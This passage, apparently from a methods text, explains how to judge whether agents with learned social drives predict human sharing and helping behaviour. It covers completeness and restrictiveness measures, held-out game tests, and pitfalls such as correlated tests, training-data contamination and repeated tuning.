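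A ceiling based on a different population is less strict. *General Social Agents* (Manning and Horton, 2026) studies a game in which two players each request between 11 and 20 shekels. Both get what they request, and a player who asks for exactly one shekel less than the other gets 20 more. Among the 108 students in the original experiment, the most common request was 17. When Manning and Horton ran a version online with the numbers 1 to 10, the most common choice was 8, which corresponds to 18. In two of three comparable games, language-model agents tuned on the students' choices predicted the online players better than the students' own choices did. An agent can therefore predict people better than an old human sample does without predicting them perfectly.

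### Completeness

Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Completeness of Theories*, turned this idea into a measure. A model's *completeness* is the share of the achievable improvement in prediction that it delivers:

completeness = (naive error − model error) / (naive error − best possible error)

Predicting each person's response from other people's average response in the same situation gives an estimate of the lowest possible error. This requires many responses to each situation.

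Fudenberg, Gao and Liang (2020), in *How Flexible is that Functional Form?*, applied the completeness measure to how people value gambles. Participants stated the guaranteed payment they considered as good as a gamble. A naive rule that predicts the gamble's average payout had a mean squared error of 98.32. A version of prospect theory, in which people misjudge probabilities, had an error of 63.75, and the lowest possible error was 61.87. The theory's completeness is therefore (98.32 − 63.75) / (98.32 − 61.87), or 95%, even though its error looks large. Fudenberg and Kleinberg's team tried models of how people imitate random sequences, and the best was only 24% complete.

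For a social drive, the null agent is a natural naive rule. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (Liang, 2025) explains that if completeness is low, a better model could improve predictions from the same information. If completeness is high, further improvement requires new information, such as how well the giver knows the recipient.

Completeness depends on which situations the experimenters chose, and it can hide differences between people. *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity* (2024) points out that the benchmark is the best model of a single representative person. An agent that gives exactly 28% every time could therefore score 100% on completeness for ordinary dictator games.

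### Restrictiveness

A model can also score high on completeness because it can fit almost any data. To measure this, Fudenberg, Gao and Liang generate random datasets that obey a few basic assumptions, such as that people prefer more money to less. They fit the model to each dataset and divide its error by the naive rule's error. The average of these ratios is the model's *restrictiveness*, which is 0 for a model that fits everything and 1 for one that does no better than the naive rule. The version of prospect theory that was 95% complete had a restrictiveness of 0.29. Removing one of its three parameters raised this to 0.49 and lowered completeness only to 91%.

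In the earlier lever example, an agent can give something up to feed a neighbour whose need is visible or hidden, with or without a watcher. Across these four conditions, there are 16 possible patterns of helping and not helping. If we assume that neither visible need nor a watcher ever makes helping less likely, only six patterns remain.

An agent with Sympathy Reward alone can produce three of the six patterns, depending on w: never helping, helping only when the need is visible, and always helping. For a pattern picked at random, the closest version of this agent gets an average of 0.67 conditions wrong, while an agent that never helps gets 2 wrong. The restrictiveness of Sympathy Reward is therefore 0.67/2, or 0.33. An agent with both drives can produce all six patterns, so its restrictiveness is zero, and we would learn nothing from a perfect fit beyond what we had assumed.

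Better data can solve this problem. Suppose the experimenters record the highest cost at which people still help in each condition. Under the formula for the two-drive agent, a watcher must then raise that cost by the same amount whether the need is visible or hidden. Many possible results would contradict the formula.

Designers can also make a drive more restrictive by limiting its strength to plausible values in advance. If w cannot exceed 1, for example, an agent with Sympathy Reward alone can no longer help in all four conditions. In *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories*, Einsiedler (2026) measured how well theories of choice between gambles predict when their parameters come from earlier research instead of being fitted to the data. Prospect theory kept 66% of the completeness it had after fitting, and the simpler expected utility theory kept 85%. A theory based on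 aversion to disappointment kept only 3%, so nearly all of its apparent success came from fitting.

Counting a model's parameters is a poor way to measure its flexibility. In *Theory as Data Compression*, Cueva (2026) simulated data from two theories with two parameters each. Standard criteria that penalise extra parameters identified the true theory over 99% of the time when it was the more flexible one, but only 48% of the time when it was the less flexible one. Cueva also notes that completeness and restrictiveness often rank models differently, and proposes a single measure that rewards a good fit and penalises flexibility. This is convenient for ranking drives, but a designer should still look at fit and flexibility separately, because a badly fitting drive and a flexible one need different changes.

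We can't list every behaviour that an agent with a neural network could learn. In *Could It Have Fit Anything?*, Fudenberg, Gao and You (2026) deal with this by running the whole fitting procedure on made-up data. They compared two ways of using the same language model to predict how people value gambles. The two were almost equally complete, at 98.8% and 98.9%, but restrictiveness was 0.328 when the model wrote its prediction program without running any code and 0.025 when it could test and revise the program.

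A designer can check whether a good fit supports a drive by running the tuning procedure on invented human results. If the agent fits these as well as the real ones, the real fit is not evidence for the drive. A poor fit to invented results is harder to interpret, because the agent may have failed to learn.

### Tuning on some games and testing on others

Manning and Horton also tested whether agents tuned on one kind of sharing game could predict behaviour in others. They prompted the language model GPT-4o with scores from 1 to 10 for how much a player cared about total earnings, the player's own earnings and fairness. They adjusted these scores for three simulated players until the players' choices resembled those of people in six dictator games.

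They then kept the numbers fixed and tested the simulated players on 20 two-stage games, in which one person either picks an allocation or lets a second person choose between two others. Finally, they designed eight new three-player games, preregistered their plans and recruited 494 people to play. The table shows the average gap between the proportions of people and simulated players who chose a given option.

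| Games | Untuned model | Tuned players |
|---|---|---|
| Six dictator games (used for tuning) | 0.42 | 0.20 |
| 20 two-stage games, first player | 0.52 | 0.17 |
| 20 two-stage games, second player | 0.29 | 0.15 |
| Eight new three-player games | 0.259 | 0.206 |

The tuned players did better than the untuned model in every test, but the untuned model is easy to beat. Based on the published human results, an agent that tossed a coin in the two-stage games would have an average error of 0.21 as the first player and 0.27 as the second. The tuned players were clearly better than a coin in the second role but only slightly better in the first. In the new games, tuning reduced the error by about a fifth, which is decent evidence that some of the gains from tuning carried over to other games. It is weak evidence about innate drives, because the players were following written instructions rather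 than learning from a reward.

Manning and Horton explain why holding out a random half of the data from one game isn't enough. If people offer between $6 and $9 in a $20 dictator game, an agent told to pick a number from 6 to 9 will match both halves. In a $5 game, the agent can't follow that instruction. They found the same problem in the shekel game, where agents each told to always pick a particular number fitted the original results perfectly but did worse than the untuned model on two variants.

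A designer should therefore hold out whole situations, as the test set for Sympathy Reward does. Changing an agent's partners is an easy way to create more situations. Villin and Dimitrakakis note that adding a third agent to a two-player task makes three pairs, so each agent can be observed with two partners.

### How a test set goes wrong

Some tests measure nearly the same thing, and their scores rise and fall together whenever the designer changes the agent. If an agent passes one of four held-out tests, and the designer adds two more dictator games that it also passes, it has now passed half the tests instead of a quarter, although it is no more like a person. If three tests correlate at 0.5, their average is only as precise as the average of 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.5) = 1.5 independent tests. It is better to group related tests and count each group once.

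Adding the scores together causes a different problem, because a good total can hide a very large miss on one test. Suppose an agent's scores on six tests, ignoring their signs, are 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 4.0. The average is 1.0, which looks like a comfortable pass. But if the 4.0 comes from the test in which nobody can know who helped, the agent probably helps only for approval. The designer should therefore report every score and decide in advance which tests the agent must pass individually.

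Agents that learn from text may have been trained on descriptions of the experiments. Fudenberg, Gao and You warn that their language models' training data might have included the public data on gambles. An agent with this problem does well on the published version of an experiment but much worse when the designer changes the amounts or the story. It may also reproduce famous results that later failed to replicate, such as greater generosity in front of pictures of eyes.

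An agent trained only in simulation hasn't read about human experiments, but a designer who knows that people are more likely to return lost wallets that contain keys may build the simulated wallets with that result in mind. The best protection is a new human experiment. Manning and Horton collected the agents' answers to their new versions of the shekel game before any people played them.

The most tempting mistake is to keep adjusting the agent until it passes. Suppose a designer tries 20 versions, and each has a 10% chance of passing the held-out tests by luck. The chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%. The designer can recognize this mistake when scores improve on the tests they keep checking but not on new ones. The version that passed may also fail when the designer retrains it from a different random start.

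Liang describes the usual precaution in machine learning, which is to divide the data into a training set for fitting the model, a validation set for comparing versions, and a test set used only for the final evaluation. For Sympathy Reward, the dictator gifts can be the training set. The wallet and avoided-information results suit validation because the null agent might match them anyway. The designer can save the toddlers' unseen helping and the compulsory transfer for a single test at the end, and should report how many versions they tried before it.
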